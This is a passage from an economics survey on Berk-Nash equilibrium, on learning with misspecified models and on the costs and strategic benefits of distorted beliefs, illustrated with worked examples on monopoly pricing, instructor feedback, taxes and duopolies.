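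In the only equilibrium, she charges the low price 35 times in 36 and the high price once. The best fit is then a = 40 and b = 3.33, so she expects revenue of 66.7 from either price. Her average revenue is indeed 66.7, although she underestimates sales at the low price and overestimates them at the high one. If she knew the truth, she would always charge 2 and receive 68.

### When does an equilibrium exist?

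Esponda and Pouzo prove that every game in their framework has at least one Berk-Nash equilibrium if players can mix actions as the monopolist does. The usual proof for Nash equilibrium does not work here because two strategies can each be optimal under a different best-fitting belief even when no single belief makes a mixture of them optimal. Esponda and Pouzo instead add small random shocks to the payoffs, show that an equilibrium exists in this altered game, and let the shocks shrink to zero.

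The theorem assumes that the numbers of players, states, signals, actions and consequences are finite. It also makes three assumptions about each subjective model:

- Finitely many numbers describe each θ, and the set of all θ is bounded and includes its boundary.
- A small change in θ changes the predicted probabilities only slightly.
- If a description treats something possible as impossible, there are other descriptions arbitrarily close to it that do not.

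The last assumption is the least obvious, and the authors show what goes wrong without it. Suppose an agent can take action A, which succeeds one time in four, or action B, which succeeds three times in four. The agent can consider only two descriptions of these actions. In the first, A never succeeds and B succeeds three times in four, while in the second, each succeeds one time in four. The payoffs make A optimal under the first description and B optimal under the second.

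If the agent ever takes A, A's occasional successes rule out the description in which A never succeeds, and the other description makes B optimal. But if the agent takes only B, the description in which A never succeeds fits the evidence perfectly, and it makes A optimal. So neither action alone is an equilibrium. Mixing them does not produce one either, because any mixture includes A. An equilibrium would exist if the agent could also consider descriptions that give A a very small chance of success.

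Many economic models have a continuous range of prices or incomes, which the theorem does not cover. *On Existence of Berk-Nash Equilibria in Misspecified Markov Decision Processes with Infinite Spaces* (Anderson, Duanmu and colleagues, 2022) extends the existence result to many such cases in a related setting, where an agent's action also affects the situation it faces next.

### Older concepts as special cases

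When a subjective model contains the truth, its best-fitting descriptions have zero misfit, so they match the truth for every action the player takes. Her beliefs about those actions are therefore correct. If the best-fitting descriptions also agree about the actions she does not take, all her beliefs are correct, and the equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium. If they disagree, she may be wrong about the actions she does not take, and the equilibrium is self-confirming. As the table shows, the other special cases come from models that exclude the truth.

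| Concept | Subjective model | What the player's evidence covers |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Contains the truth | Enough to settle beliefs about all actions |
| Self-confirming equilibrium | Contains the truth | Possibly only the actions she takes |
| Fully cursed equilibrium | Treats others' actions as unrelated to the state, given her own information | Others' actions and the state, after every round |
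| Analogy-based expectation equilibrium | Treats others' actions as unrelated to the state within each class | Others' actions and the state, after every round |
| Esponda's behavioural equilibrium | The same as for fully cursed equilibrium | The value of the item only after a trade |

A player can reach an analogy-based expectation equilibrium for either of our two reasons. In Esponda and Pouzo's version, she sees every detail but cannot conceive that behaviour differs within a class. In Jehiel and Koessler's version, which Esponda and Pouzo also report, she sees only averages for each class and adopts the simplest of the many beliefs that fit them. Her behaviour is the same in both cases, but more detailed records would correct her only in the second.

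A model can be wrong about causes without being misspecified, because misspecification depends only on the model's predictions. In an example that Esponda and Pouzo take from Thomas Sargent, unemployment falls only when inflation is higher than the public expected, but the government believes that inflation itself lowers unemployment. Suppose unemployment is 5 per cent when there is no surprise, and each point of surprise inflation lowers it by half a point. If the public expects inflation of 2.5 per cent, unemployment is 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − 2.5), or 6.25 − 0.5 × inflation. The government's model includes this line, so its predictions are perfect as long as the public's forecast stays at 2.5 per cent.

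If the government wants to minimise the sum of squared inflation and squared unemployment, its best choice is inflation of 2.5 per cent, which is what the public expects. Unemployment stays at 5 per cent. A government that understood the role of surprise, but took the public's forecast as given, would choose the same policy. The result is therefore an ordinary Nash equilibrium, even though the government is wrong about the economy.

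### The instructor who ignores regression to the mean

Esponda and Pouzo's best-known type of error comes from a story by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. An instructor watches a student perform, praises or criticises him, and then watches him perform again. The two performances are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so nothing the instructor says makes any difference. A better performance tends to follow an unusually bad one because most performances are better than that, and a worse one tends to follow an unusually good one. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

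The instructor wants the second performance to be good, but she dislikes insincerity. Criticising an above-average performance, or praising a below-average one, lowers her payoff by 2 for each unit by which the performance differs from the average. Since feedback has no effect, her best policy is to be sincere, criticising the half of students who perform below average and praising the rest.

She believes that the second performance equals the first, plus an effect of criticism or praise, plus random noise. This subjective model does not allow for regression to the mean. She learns the size of each effect from experience, and the best-fitting value is the average change in performance that follows that kind of feedback.

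Suppose she criticises every performance below some cut-off T and praises every performance above it. Let f(T) be the height of the bell curve at T and F(T) the share of performances below T. The criticised performances average −f(T)/F(T), and the next ones average 0, so criticism appears to raise performance by f(T)/F(T). The praised performances average f(T)/(1 − F(T)), so praise appears to lower performance by that amount. The apparent advantage of criticism over praise is the sum of the two,

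f(T)/F(T) + f(T)/(1 − F(T)) = f(T) / ( F(T) × (1 − F(T)) ).

At the cut-off, this advantage must just offset the cost of insincerity, which is 2T. The equilibrium condition is therefore

2T = f(T) / ( F(T) × (1 − F(T)) ).

The solution is a T of about 0.88. There, f is 0.271 and F is 0.811, so the right-hand side is 0.271/(0.811 × 0.189), or about 1.76, which matches 2T. The instructor criticises 81 per cent of her students instead of 50 per cent. The extra 31 per cent performed above average, and criticising them lowers her objective payoff by about 0.26 per student, averaged over the whole class, with no offsetting gain.

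The instructor's own policy strengthens the illusion. If she starts by being sincere, her cut-off T is 0, and criticism appears to raise performance by 0.80 while praise appears to lower it by 0.80. Given this apparent advantage of 1.60 for criticism, she raises the cut-off to 0.80 and insincerely criticizes performances between 0 and 0.80. She now praises only very good performances, which are followed by larger falls, so the apparent advantage of criticism grows to 1.73. She then raises the cut-off to 0.87, and the process continues until the cut-off reaches 0.88 and the advantage 1.76. At that point, criticism appears to raise performance by only 0.33, less than at the start, but praise appears to lower it by 1.43.

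The instructor criticises more students when the penalty for insincerity is smaller. At a penalty of 1.5 per unit, the cut-off is about 1.31 and she criticises 90 per cent of students. Esponda and Pouzo note that in the limit, instructors who care only about performance only criticise. The cut-off grows without bound well before the penalty reaches zero, because the apparent harm from praise, f(T)/(1 − F(T)), is greater than T for every T. At a penalty of 1 per unit or less, therefore, no finite cut-off satisfies the equilibrium condition.

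The instructor has plenty of evidence, since she uses both kinds of feedback all the time and sees every result. If she plotted second performances against first ones, she would see no trend, whereas her model implies an upward slope among students who received the same feedback. But her model fixes that slope at 1, so she never concludes that there is no trend. If it allowed any slope, she would learn that the slope is 0 and that neither praise nor criticism has an effect.

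### What the modeller has to supply

Berk-Nash equilibrium takes the subjective model as given, so the modeller has to choose it, and small differences between models can matter. Esponda and Pouzo compare two ways of misunderstanding a progressive income tax. To put numbers on their example, suppose that someone who earns z thousand pays z²/400 thousand in tax, and that the effort of earning it is as bad for her as losing another z²/400 thousand. She does best by earning 100 thousand, which leaves her with the equivalent of 50 thousand after tax and effort. The tax then takes a quarter of her income but half of any small additional amount.

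Suppose she believes the tax is a fixed percentage of income. She learns her average rate and mistakes it for the rate on additional income, so she works too much. In equilibrium she earns 133 thousand and is left with 44.4 thousand. If she instead believes the tax is a fixed amount plus a fixed percentage, she is still wrong, but the best-fitting line has the correct slope at the income she earns, so she earns exactly 100 thousand and loses nothing. Both beliefs are linear, so an economist who knows only that she "thinks the tax is linear" cannot tell whether her mistake makes her worse off.

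As with other models of distorted beliefs, the modeller has to justify the choice of subjective model with reasons independent of the behaviour to be explained. If the subjective model contains only one description, that description is the best fit whatever the data.

Esponda and Pouzo recommend starting from a plausible misunderstanding and deriving the belief from it, because a belief that is simply assumed, such as the instructor's belief that criticism works, may not hold in a new setting. Suppose her school tells her to praise or criticise at random. Praised and criticised students then perform equally well on average, both before and after the feedback. Even with her misspecified model, she would learn that neither kind of feedback has any effect. A modeller who had fixed her belief in criticism's advantage at 1.76 would miss this change. If she later chose her own feedback again, new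 data would gradually restore her false belief.

Esponda and Pouzo list several of economists' explanations for why people might use a wrong model: mental shortcuts, the difficulty of finding patterns in complex data, the effort that attention takes, and the wish to avoid over-fitting, which means mistaking noise for a pattern. Avoiding over-fitting can be sensible. With only a few years of tax bills, a straight line may predict the next one better than a flexible curve, even though the true schedule is curved. How long the error should last also depends on its cause, since someone who chose a simple model for lack of data has reason to adopt a richer one as her records grow.

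Other false beliefs do not fit the framework naturally. Esponda and Pouzo mention those that arise from limited memory, self-deception and calculations too complex to carry out. For example, an instructor who forgot most of her successes with praise might also come to believe that criticism works better, but a richer subjective model would not solve her problem, because the fault would be in how she handles the evidence.

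## Does learning with a wrong model settle down?

Berk-Nash equilibrium describes a state that an agent would not leave. To assess an agent with it, we also need to know whether learning takes the agent there.

### Where behaviour can settle

Esponda and Pouzo (2016) answer part of this question. They study players who repeat the same game, update their beliefs by Bayes' rule and choose whatever looks best for the current round alone. Small random shocks to the payoffs ensure that a tiny change in beliefs never causes an abrupt change in behaviour. If the players' strategies converge, they converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium of the game with these shocks.

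Once a player's behaviour has almost stopped changing, each action supplies a steady share of her evidence. Her belief then concentrates on the descriptions that best fit this mixture of evidence. Since she always chooses what is optimal under her belief, the behaviour she has settled on must be optimal under a best-fitting belief, as the definition requires. Esponda and Pouzo extend the result to players who look ahead, provided that all the best-fitting descriptions make the same predictions about the results of the actions the players take. Without this condition, players might still want to experiment.

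The theorem identifies where behaviour can settle, but it doesn't guarantee that behaviour will settle or that learning can reach every equilibrium. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) gives an example, originally Berk's, of beliefs that never settle. A coin is fair, but the agent believes the probability of heads is either 0.25 or 0.75, which fit equally well. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75 and each tail divides them by three, so if the agent starts with even odds, its beliefs depend only on the lead of heads over tails. After 55 heads and 45 tails, the odds are 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, in favour of 0.75. With a fair coin, the lead keeps returning to zero and eventually exceeds any number in both directions, so the agent swings forever between near-certainty of 0.75 and near-certainty of 0.25.

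Now suppose that before each toss the agent can buy a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 on heads, or a similar ticket on tails. Each ticket loses 0.1 on average, so the agent should buy neither. Buying neither is a Berk-Nash equilibrium, because an agent that thinks 0.25 and 0.75 equally likely expects heads half the time. But the agent holds this belief only when it has seen equal numbers of heads and tails. With a lead of one head, it expects heads 62.5 per cent of the time and buys a ticket, so it never settles on the equilibrium.

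Li and Oikonomou (2024), in *Dynamics and Contracts for an Agent with Misspecified Beliefs*, report a later result by Drew Fudenberg, Giacomo Lanzani and Philipp Strack that excludes such cases, because only a "uniform" Berk-Nash equilibrium can be a long-run outcome. Roughly, this means the action must remain defensible whichever of the tied descriptions the agent comes to believe, which is not true of declining both tickets.

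Esponda and Pouzo (2016) recover a converse by choosing the players' initial beliefs and letting players make mistakes that shrink to nothing over time. Learning can then reach any equilibrium in which the best-fitting descriptions agree about the actions taken. Following an idea from Fudenberg and Kreps, players start out convinced that the equilibrium strategy is right and abandon it only if the evidence against it is strong. As they keep playing it, they gather data that support it. This shows that an equilibrium can be reached from some starting point, which is much weaker than showing that a given agent is likely to reach it.

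### The monopolist who keeps changing her price

The monopolist who can charge 2 or 10 never settles on a price, because her data from either price make the other look better. She sells 34 units on average at the low price and 2 at the high one, and none of the demand lines she considers predicts both averages.

To follow her over time, suppose she has tried each price once, sales always equal their true averages, and she always acts on the best-fitting line.

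| Past rounds at 2 | Past rounds at 10 | Best-fitting line | Expected revenue at 2 | Expected revenue at 10 | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 39 − 3.5 × price | 64.0 | 40.0 | 2 |
| 36 | 1 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 67.2 | 10 |
| 36 | 2 | 40 − 3.47 × price | 66.1 | 53.5 | 2 |
| 71 | 2 | 40 − 3.33 × price | 66.7 | 66.9 | 10 |
| 71 | 3 | 40 − 3.41 × price | 66.4 | 58.9 | 2 |

Rounds at the low price gradually outweigh her one bad experience with the high price, and in round 38 she tries the high price again. She expects to sell 6.7 units but sells 2, so she goes back to the low price. The same thing happens in rounds 74 and 110, and about every 36 rounds after that. With random variation in sales, the timing would be less regular, but she would still keep switching. Esponda and Pouzo credit Yaw Nyarko with a special case of this example, which he published in 1991.

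Her price never converges, but the share of rounds in which she charges 2 approaches 35/36, its value in the Berk-Nash equilibrium. She reaches this mixture without ever choosing at random. An assessor who watched her for 30 rounds could easily conclude that she had settled on the low price.

### From actions to frequencies

Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models*, built a general theory on this observation. They show that, in the long run, the frequencies of an agent's past actions roughly determine which descriptions fit best, and so what it does next. Let s be the share of past rounds in which the monopolist charged 2. After t rounds, the next round changes this share to

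s + (x − s)/(t + 1),

where x is 1 if she charges 2 and 0 if she charges 10. When s is below 35/36, she charges 2 and the share rises. When s is above 35/36, she charges 10 and the share falls. The steps shrink as t grows, so the share closes in on 35/36.

With more actions, Esponda and colleagues approximate the path of the action frequencies by a generalised differential equation that allows several directions of movement where the agent is indifferent between actions. They found that the frequencies converge in some known examples where actions do not, but they also give examples where the frequencies keep moving. The journal version appeared in 2021, and Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2022) published a corrigendum.

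Esponda and colleagues note in a preliminary draft of their 2019 paper that even if the frequencies of an agent's actions converge, they may not form an equilibrium of a familiar kind. This can happen when two descriptions fit the data equally well and each justifies a different action. An agent that alternates between the two beliefs may take both actions in steady proportions, although no single belief makes both optimal.

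Li and Oikonomou prove that when an agent has two actions, and its beliefs avoid certain exact ties, the action frequencies always converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium. They also construct an example with three or more actions where the frequencies do not converge. Under a standard conjecture in computer science, they show, computing even an approximate equilibrium can take time that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, so no simple learning rule could find one quickly in every such problem. These results seriously limit the concept's use for agents with many possible actions, unless the problem has some helpful structure. Esponda and colleagues mention one such case, an overconfident agent studied by Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack, who proved that its behavior converges because its beliefs and actions push each other in a consistent direction.

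Li and Oikonomou are mainly interested in contracts. An employer cannot see whether a worker makes an effort, so she pays for results. Suppose a success is worth 10 to her, effort raises the chance of success from 10 to 20 per cent, and effort costs the worker 0.2. A bonus of 2 is just enough to make effort worthwhile, and the employer keeps 0.2 × 8 = 1.6 on average. If the worker wrongly believes that effort raises the chance only to 15 per cent, the bonus has to be 4 and the employer keeps 1.2, a quarter less. Li and Oikonomou prove that even a minor misspecification can substantially reduce the revenue from the best contract. They restrict this part of their analysis to two actions, where they can rely on convergence.

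Mira Frick, Ryota Iijima and Yuhta Ishii study convergence and how robust an equilibrium's stability is, both for single agents and for people who learn from one another. Li and Oikonomou cite Frick, Iijima and Ishii's finding that people can fail to learn efficiently from others even when their models are only slightly wrong.

### Ruling actions out

An assessor may only need to know which actions an agent will eventually give up, rather than exactly where it ends up. *Berk-Nash Rationalizability* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2025) offers a way to identify those actions whether or not behaviour converges.

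*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which applies the idea to AI systems, sets out the procedure for a single agent. It starts with a set S of actions and the data that the agent would collect by playing them in some proportion. The next step is to find the descriptions that best fit those data, and then the actions that are optimal under some belief in those descriptions. The operator Γ maps S to the set of all actions found this way across every possible proportion. This new set, Γ(S), contains the actions that data from S could justify.

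A set of actions S is self-justifying if every member of S is also in Γ(S). An action is Berk-Nash rationalizable if it belongs to the largest such set. That set can be found by applying Γ to the set of all actions, then to the result, and so on, discarding the actions that no longer have a justification. Under standard technical conditions, at least one action remains.

Suppose a company is worth v to its owner, with v anywhere from 0 to 100, and v + 30 to the naive buyer who learns only from her purchases. If she has always bid x, the companies she bought were worth 30 + x/2 to her on average. The best bid then seems to her to be half of that, or 15 + x/4.

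In the first round, the data can come from any bid from 0 to 100. A buyer who has always bid 0 has bought nothing, so any average value from 30 to 130 fits her evidence, and any bid from 15 to 65 could look best to her. Data from higher bids justify no bids outside this range. In the second round, the data can come only from bids between 15 and 65, and they justify bids from 18.75 to 31.25. The third round leaves bids from 19.7 to 22.8, and the range keeps shrinking towards 20.

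Esponda and Pouzo prove that every action an agent plays infinitely often, or comes arbitrarily close to infinitely often, lies in the surviving set. If only one action survives, behaviour converges to it with probability one. The buyer therefore ends up bidding 20, whatever she believed at first. The objectively best bid, 30, drops out in the third round, so even if she starts with it, her own purchases will lead her away from it.

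The procedure eliminates neither of the monopolist's two prices, because data from each price make the other look optimal to her. Neither price is an equilibrium by itself, however. The result correctly allows for her switching between them, but it doesn't show that she charges the low price 35 times in 36.

By the theorem, any action that an agent keeps playing must survive the procedure, but the agent may stop playing an action that survives. In the commuter example, the main road takes 30 minutes and the back road takes 20, though the commuter thinks the back road takes 40. The main road survives because no trip along it contradicts her belief about the back road, and the back road survives because it is in fact faster. Once she takes the back road and learns how long it takes, she will not return to the main road. Whether she ever tries the back road depends on her initial beliefs, which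 the procedure does not use.

Elimination is therefore more informative than survival. If a harmful action is eliminated, an agent that meets the theorem's conditions will take it only finitely many times, though that number could be large because the theorem gives no bound on when the agent will stop. If the action survives, the agent may or may not persist in it. Xu and colleagues, who also report oscillating behaviour in language models, call an AI system guaranteed to be safe only if all its surviving actions are acceptable. A system could fail this standard even though it would never settle on a harmful action.

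In games with several players, the data depend on everyone's actions. Esponda and Pouzo connect Berk-Nash rationalizability to ordinary rationalizability, which repeatedly discards actions that are not best responses to any belief about the others' remaining actions. When players have a correct model, Berk-Nash rationalizability is at least as strict as ordinary rationalizability, and if there are only two players, both allow the same actions.

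### Agents that doubt their own model

The agents discussed so far never suspect that their models are wrong, however badly those models predict. In their 2026 chapter, Esponda and Pouzo call this natural when an agent does not recognise its own bias, but note that many agents know their models are approximations. Researchers have begun to study which wrong models such agents keep and how they should guard against error.

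Lanzani, in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, studies an agent that uses its descriptions of the world but fears that none is exactly right. It values an action a at

Σ μ(q) × min over p of [ E_p(u) + (1/λ) × D(p‖q) ],

where μ(q) is the probability it gives to description q, E_p(u) is the expected payoff of the action under a distribution p, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For each description, the agent imagines an opponent who replaces q with a less favourable p. The second term penalises the opponent for straying far from q. The number λ measures the agent's concern. When it is close to zero, the penalty is so large that the agent in effect trusts its descriptions. As it grows, the agent guards against increasingly distant alternatives.

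The software agent from the earlier example puts the chance of failure at 0.05, gains 10 from a release that works and loses 90 from one that fails. If it trusts its model completely, it values a release at 5. At λ = 0.01, it values the release at 1.8, which is still better than the 0 it gets from testing. At λ = 0.02, the value is −3.9, so it tests. In that case, it guards against a distribution with a failure chance of 0.28. The agent still estimates the chance of failure at 0.05, but it now acts much like one that knows the true rate of 0.3.

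In Lanzani's model, concern rises when the agent's descriptions explain past data badly and falls when they explain them well. The long-run result depends on how strictly the agent judges the fit:

- A lenient agent blames too much of the unexplained evidence on chance. Its actions converge to a Berk-Nash equilibrium.
- A demanding agent treats early failures to predict as a statistician would treat long-run failures. It ends up preparing for the worst distribution that assigns no probability to truly impossible outcomes. For the software agent, this means assuming that every release will fail, so it always tests.
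- A "statistically sophisticated" agent judges the fit by a likelihood ratio, which compares how well different descriptions predict the data. If its behaviour settles, it settles on an action that is optimal under a moderate level of concern, and the fit of its best description determines that level.

The result for lenient agents probably holds only if their behaviour settles, as the 2016 theorem also requires. The monopolist trusts her model completely, and her price never converges.

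Lanzani argues that agents should doubt their models, because an agent without doubts can do worse in the long run than a safe option would guarantee. For example, the software agent that cannot conceive of failure rates above 0.05 never stops releasing and loses 20 per release on average, although testing would guarantee 0. Lanzani shows that the sophisticated rule is the only one that both secures the guaranteed payoff when the model is wrong and, when the model is right, adds no losses beyond the usual ones from evidence that never arrives.

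An agent's doubt about its own models can also prevent its behaviour from settling. When a central bank follows a cautious policy, one of its models predicts the results well, and the bank becomes less concerned that its models are wrong. It then tries a more aggressive policy, its models predict badly, and it returns to caution. Lanzani uses this mechanism to explain cycles in monetary policy, and shows how often such an agent takes each action in the long run.

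He also applies the theory to Rees-Jones and Taubinsky's study of income tax. About 40 per cent of people held beliefs that matched a linear simplification of the tax schedule, but 20 per cent fewer acted on it. People who distrust their simplified model would behave this way, but people who make mistakes when turning beliefs into choices might too, so the gap by itself is not strong evidence of doubt.

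Formenti extends the analysis to games in which players doubt their models and see only part of what others do. In a self-confirming equilibrium under model misspecification, each player has a set of conjectures that her feedback cannot disprove. She best responds by maximizing a cautious valuation like Lanzani's, instead of her expected payoff, to guard against the possibility that all of these conjectures are wrong.

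This caution can undo even a Nash equilibrium. In the coin game, Ann gets 4 if both players show heads and 1 if both show tails. When Bob shows heads one time in five, both actions have an expected payoff of 0.8, so Ann is willing to mix them. But heads usually gives her nothing and occasionally 4, while tails usually gives her 1. With λ = 1 in Lanzani's formula, heads is worth about 0.22 to her and tails about 0.70. She therefore strictly prefers tails and won't mix, even though her belief about Bob is correct, so the Nash equilibrium fails. Formenti proves that mixed Nash equilibria need not be self-confirming for such players, and defines a stricter "robust" version in which every action a player uses stays optimal when she allows for error.

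More informative feedback shrinks the set of actions that these equilibria can support. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not consistently shrink it. Formenti's results describe the steady states but do not show whether players who learn from experience would reach them.

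## How much does a distorted belief cost, and can it help the agent who holds it?

The cost of a distorted belief is the objective payoff an agent loses by acting on it. Some distorted beliefs cost more than others. For an agent without rivals, the cost is never negative, because no action does better than the one that is optimal under the true probabilities. An agent with rivals, however, can earn more with a distorted belief than with a correct one.

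### Ranking errors across all decisions

The software agent's loss of 20 depended on the payoffs it faced, and the same error could lead to a larger or smaller loss with different payoffs. In *Welfare Comparisons for Biased Learning* (2021, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2024), Frick, Iijima and Ishii look for rankings of biases that don't depend on the decision. In their model, an agent sees signals, updates its beliefs in a distorted way and picks the action that then looks best. One bias is less harmful than another if it gives a higher objective payoff in every decision problem.

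Frick and colleagues' main example is someone who reacts unevenly to good and bad news about her own ability. Bayes' rule requires her to multiply her odds by a signal's likelihood ratio, but she first raises that ratio to a power. A power of 1 gives the correct reaction, and a power below 1 means she reacts too weakly. They cite an experiment by Möbius and others that estimated powers of 0.27 for good news and 0.17 for bad news.

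Suppose Eve has these powers, while Frank uses 0.17 for both kinds of news. After one signal, Eve does at least as well as Frank in every decision, because she reacts more accurately to good news and the same way he does to bad news. But after many signals, Frank does better in every decision where ability matters.

To see why, suppose good news arrives 80 per cent of the time if ability is high and 20 per cent if it is low, so that each signal has a likelihood ratio of 4. Someone who starts from even odds and sees four pieces of good news and six of bad should end up with odds of 16 to 1 in favour of low ability. Frank's odds are only 1.6 to 1, but they still favour low ability because his errors cancel out when he adds up the signals. Eve's errors leave her leaning slightly towards high ability, because she gives the good news a total weight of 4 × 0.27 = 1.08 and the bad news 6 × 0.17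 = 1.02.

Frick and colleagues measure this cost with a learning efficiency index. They find the share of good news that would leave the agent unable to tell the two states apart, then compute its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true share in each state. The index is the smaller of the two divergences. For Frank, that share is one half, as it is for a correct learner, and the index is 0.223. For Eve, the share is 0.386 and the index is 0.092. When there are many signals, the chance of a wrong choice shrinks roughly like e^(−index × number of signals), so Eve needs about 2.4 times as many signals as Frank to be as reliable.

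Any bias that distorts all signals by the same power has the highest possible index. In the long run, a large bias of this kind is therefore less harmful than a tiny one that distorts signals by different powers. The number of signals needed before this ranking applies depends on the decision, so the assessor needs to know whether the agent acts on one signal or on thousands.

Here, a correct belief means certainty of the truth. An agent that only considers the truth possible can do worse than one that rules it out. Suppose a reliable supplier delivers on time 80 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 20 per cent. A buyer who knows these figures judges a supplier reliable if more than half of the deliveries in a long record were on time. A second buyer is wrongly certain that the figures are 85 and 30 per cent, so her cutoff is about 60 per cent. A third thinks the figures could be either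 80 and 20 per cent or 90 and 50 per cent. Her cutoff is about 66 per cent, because a record of 64 per cent, for example, fits an unreliable supplier at 50 per cent better than a reliable one at 80. A reliable supplier is more likely to fall below 66 per cent by bad luck than below 60, so the third buyer makes the most mistakes in long records, even though only the second has a misspecified model.

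### A wrong belief that changes what a rival does

Two firms sell the same product, have no costs and choose how much to produce. The price is 12 minus their total output. If both know this, each produces 4, the price is 4 and each earns 16.

Now suppose firm 1 is certain that the price is 15 minus total output, and never revises this belief. Firm 2 knows the true price formula and firm 1's output. Firm 1's best response is to produce half the difference between 15 and firm 2's output, while firm 2's is to produce half the difference between 12 and firm 1's output. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces 6 and firm 2 produces 3. The price is then 3, so firm 1 earns 18 and firm 2 earns 9.

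Firm 1 gains only because firm 2 reacts. If firm 2 had stayed at 4, firm 1's extra output would have pushed the price down to 2 and its own profit to 12. By cutting its output to 3, firm 2 raises firm 1's profit from 12 to 18. Firm 1's output is the most profitable one it could choose, given how firm 2 responds. Economists call this the Stackelberg output, the one a firm would choose if it could commit first and its rival then made a best response. A larger error helps less, and if firm 1 believed the intercept was above 18, it would earn less than 16.

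Firm 1 expects a price of 6 but sees 3. Suppose it now keeps the intercept of 15 but adjusts the slope, so it believes the price is 15 − b × total output and chooses b to match the prices it observes. Because the intercept is too high, the firm needs too steep a slope to explain the low prices. It then overestimates how much an extra unit of output lowers the price, so it produces less.

A firm stops expanding when the price it would get for one more unit equals what it would lose on the units it already sells, which happens when the price equals b times its own output. In equilibrium, firm 1 produces about 3.17 and firm 2 about 4.42. The price is 4.42 and firm 1's fitted slope b is 1.40, which satisfies this condition because 1.40 × 3.17 ≈ 4.42. Firm 1 earns 14.0 and firm 2 earns 19.5. The same mistaken intercept that helps firm 1 when its belief is fixed therefore hurts it when the firm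 fits the rest of its model to data, even though the model then predicts the price correctly.

Fitting a parameter to observed prices doesn't always hurt a firm. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020) studies a firm that is certain of the slope and fits the intercept. If firm 1 believes the slope is one half, it again produces 6 and earns 18. It infers an intercept of 7.5, far below the true 12, but it also underestimates how much its own output affects the price. The effect on its profit depends on whether its final belief makes it produce more or less than it otherwise would.

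| Firm 1's belief | Outputs of firms 1 and 2 | Price | Profits of firms 1 and 2 | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 4 and 4 | 4 | 16 and 16 | 32 |
| Intercept 15, never revised | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |
| Intercept 15, slope fitted | 3.17 and 4.42 | 4.42 | 14.0 and 19.5 | 28.7 |
| Slope 0.5, intercept fitted | 6 and 3 | 3 | 18 and 9 | 40.5 |

Buyers' surplus is the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay and what they do pay.

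If firm 2 also becomes certain of an intercept of 15, each firm produces 5 and earns 10. Firm 2 earns more than the 9 it made as the only realist, but both firms earn less than the 16 each made when both had correct beliefs, so their choice of beliefs is a Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Distortions that are best responses to each other

Heller and Winter argue that distorted beliefs about an opponent can persist because they give their holders a strategic advantage. In their model, each player has a function that turns the opponent's true strategy into a perceived one, and best responds to the perceived strategy. A pair of these functions is a biased-belief equilibrium if neither player could get a higher payoff with a different function, given the other's.

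The duopoly fits this definition because a firm that overestimates the intercept by 3 behaves exactly like one that underestimates its rival's output by 3. If each firm underestimates the other's output by 2.4, each produces 4.8 and earns about 11.5. If firm 1 alone corrected its beliefs, it would produce 3.2, firm 2 would expand to 5.6, and firm 1 would earn 10.2. No other distortion would earn it more than 11.5, and the same is true for firm 2, so neither has a reason to change.

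The game also has lopsided equilibria. If firm 1 believes that firm 2 produces nothing, whatever firm 2 actually does, then firm 1 always produces 6. Firm 2 does best by seeing this correctly and producing 3. Heller and Winter show that every game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which one player's belief never responds to what the other does and the other player's belief is accurate.

In these examples the firms believe what they would like to be true, since each would profit if its rival produced less. Heller and Winter find such wishful thinking in two broad classes of games. In one, which includes this duopoly, players respond to more generous behaviour by being less generous, and in the other they respond in kind. When firms with similar products set prices, for example, each wants to raise its price if the other does. A firm that overestimates its rival's price will charge more than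 it should, the rival will raise its price too, and both can make higher profits. In less common games, where one player responds in kind and the other does the opposite, the lasting bias is pessimism.

A false belief brings these advantages only if its holder is committed to acting on it and opponents respond to how the holder really behaves. Heller and Winter suggest that people may become committed through one-sided news sources, ideology or personality. They also show that if one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, biased beliefs cannot produce any new equilibrium outcome.

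The concept is open to the familiar objection that freely chosen distortions can support too many outcomes. Heller and Winter prove that without further restrictions on the beliefs and on how players respond to changes in them, a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria in many games. They also don't require beliefs to fit the evidence. For the duopoly equilibrium to last, each firm would have to keep misjudging its rival's output however often it observed the price.

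### Which wrong models survive?

He and Libgober's framework does require beliefs to fit the evidence. Two groups hold different models of the same game. Members meet at random, recognise their opponent's group, and fit their model to the evidence from all their encounters. The group that earns the higher objective payoff grows. The established model is stable if its holders earn at least as much as a small group of newcomers with another model.

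In the duopoly, newcomers who think the slope is one half earn 18 against established firms with correct models, which earn 16 against one another. The newcomers therefore spread. If they took over completely, each firm would produce 4.8 and earn about 11.5, so a distorted model can spread even though firms earn less when all of them hold it than when none do.

Newcomers who consider a wider range of slopes, including the correct one, have no such advantage, because they can learn the truth and behave like everyone else. More generally, He and Libgober argue that a wrong model can drive out a correct one only if it excludes some of the beliefs that the correct one allows. In problems where other people's actions don't affect the payoff, no wrong model can drive out a correct one.

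A fixed false belief may work as well as a misspecified model when the game never changes. When the game does change, the ability to learn becomes valuable even to agents with false beliefs. He and Libgober give an example with two equally likely games, in which players with correct beliefs earn 0.3 and 0.4, an average of 0.35. No fixed false belief earns more than 0.325 on average against such players. But newcomers can have a model that wrongly treats the result as depending only on their own action, with a different version for each game. They come to believe the version that suits the game they are in, based on the evidence they see, and earn 0.3 and 0.5, an average of 0.4.

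Whether a wrong model pays can also depend on how many people share it. He and Libgober show this with a game in which two partners each invest 1 or 2 units. Productivity is on average equal to their total investment. Each partner receives productivity times his own investment, and pays a cost if he invests 2. With a cost of 5.5, the average payoffs are:

| | Partner invests 1 | Partner invests 2 |
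|---|---|---|
| Invest 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Invest 2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |

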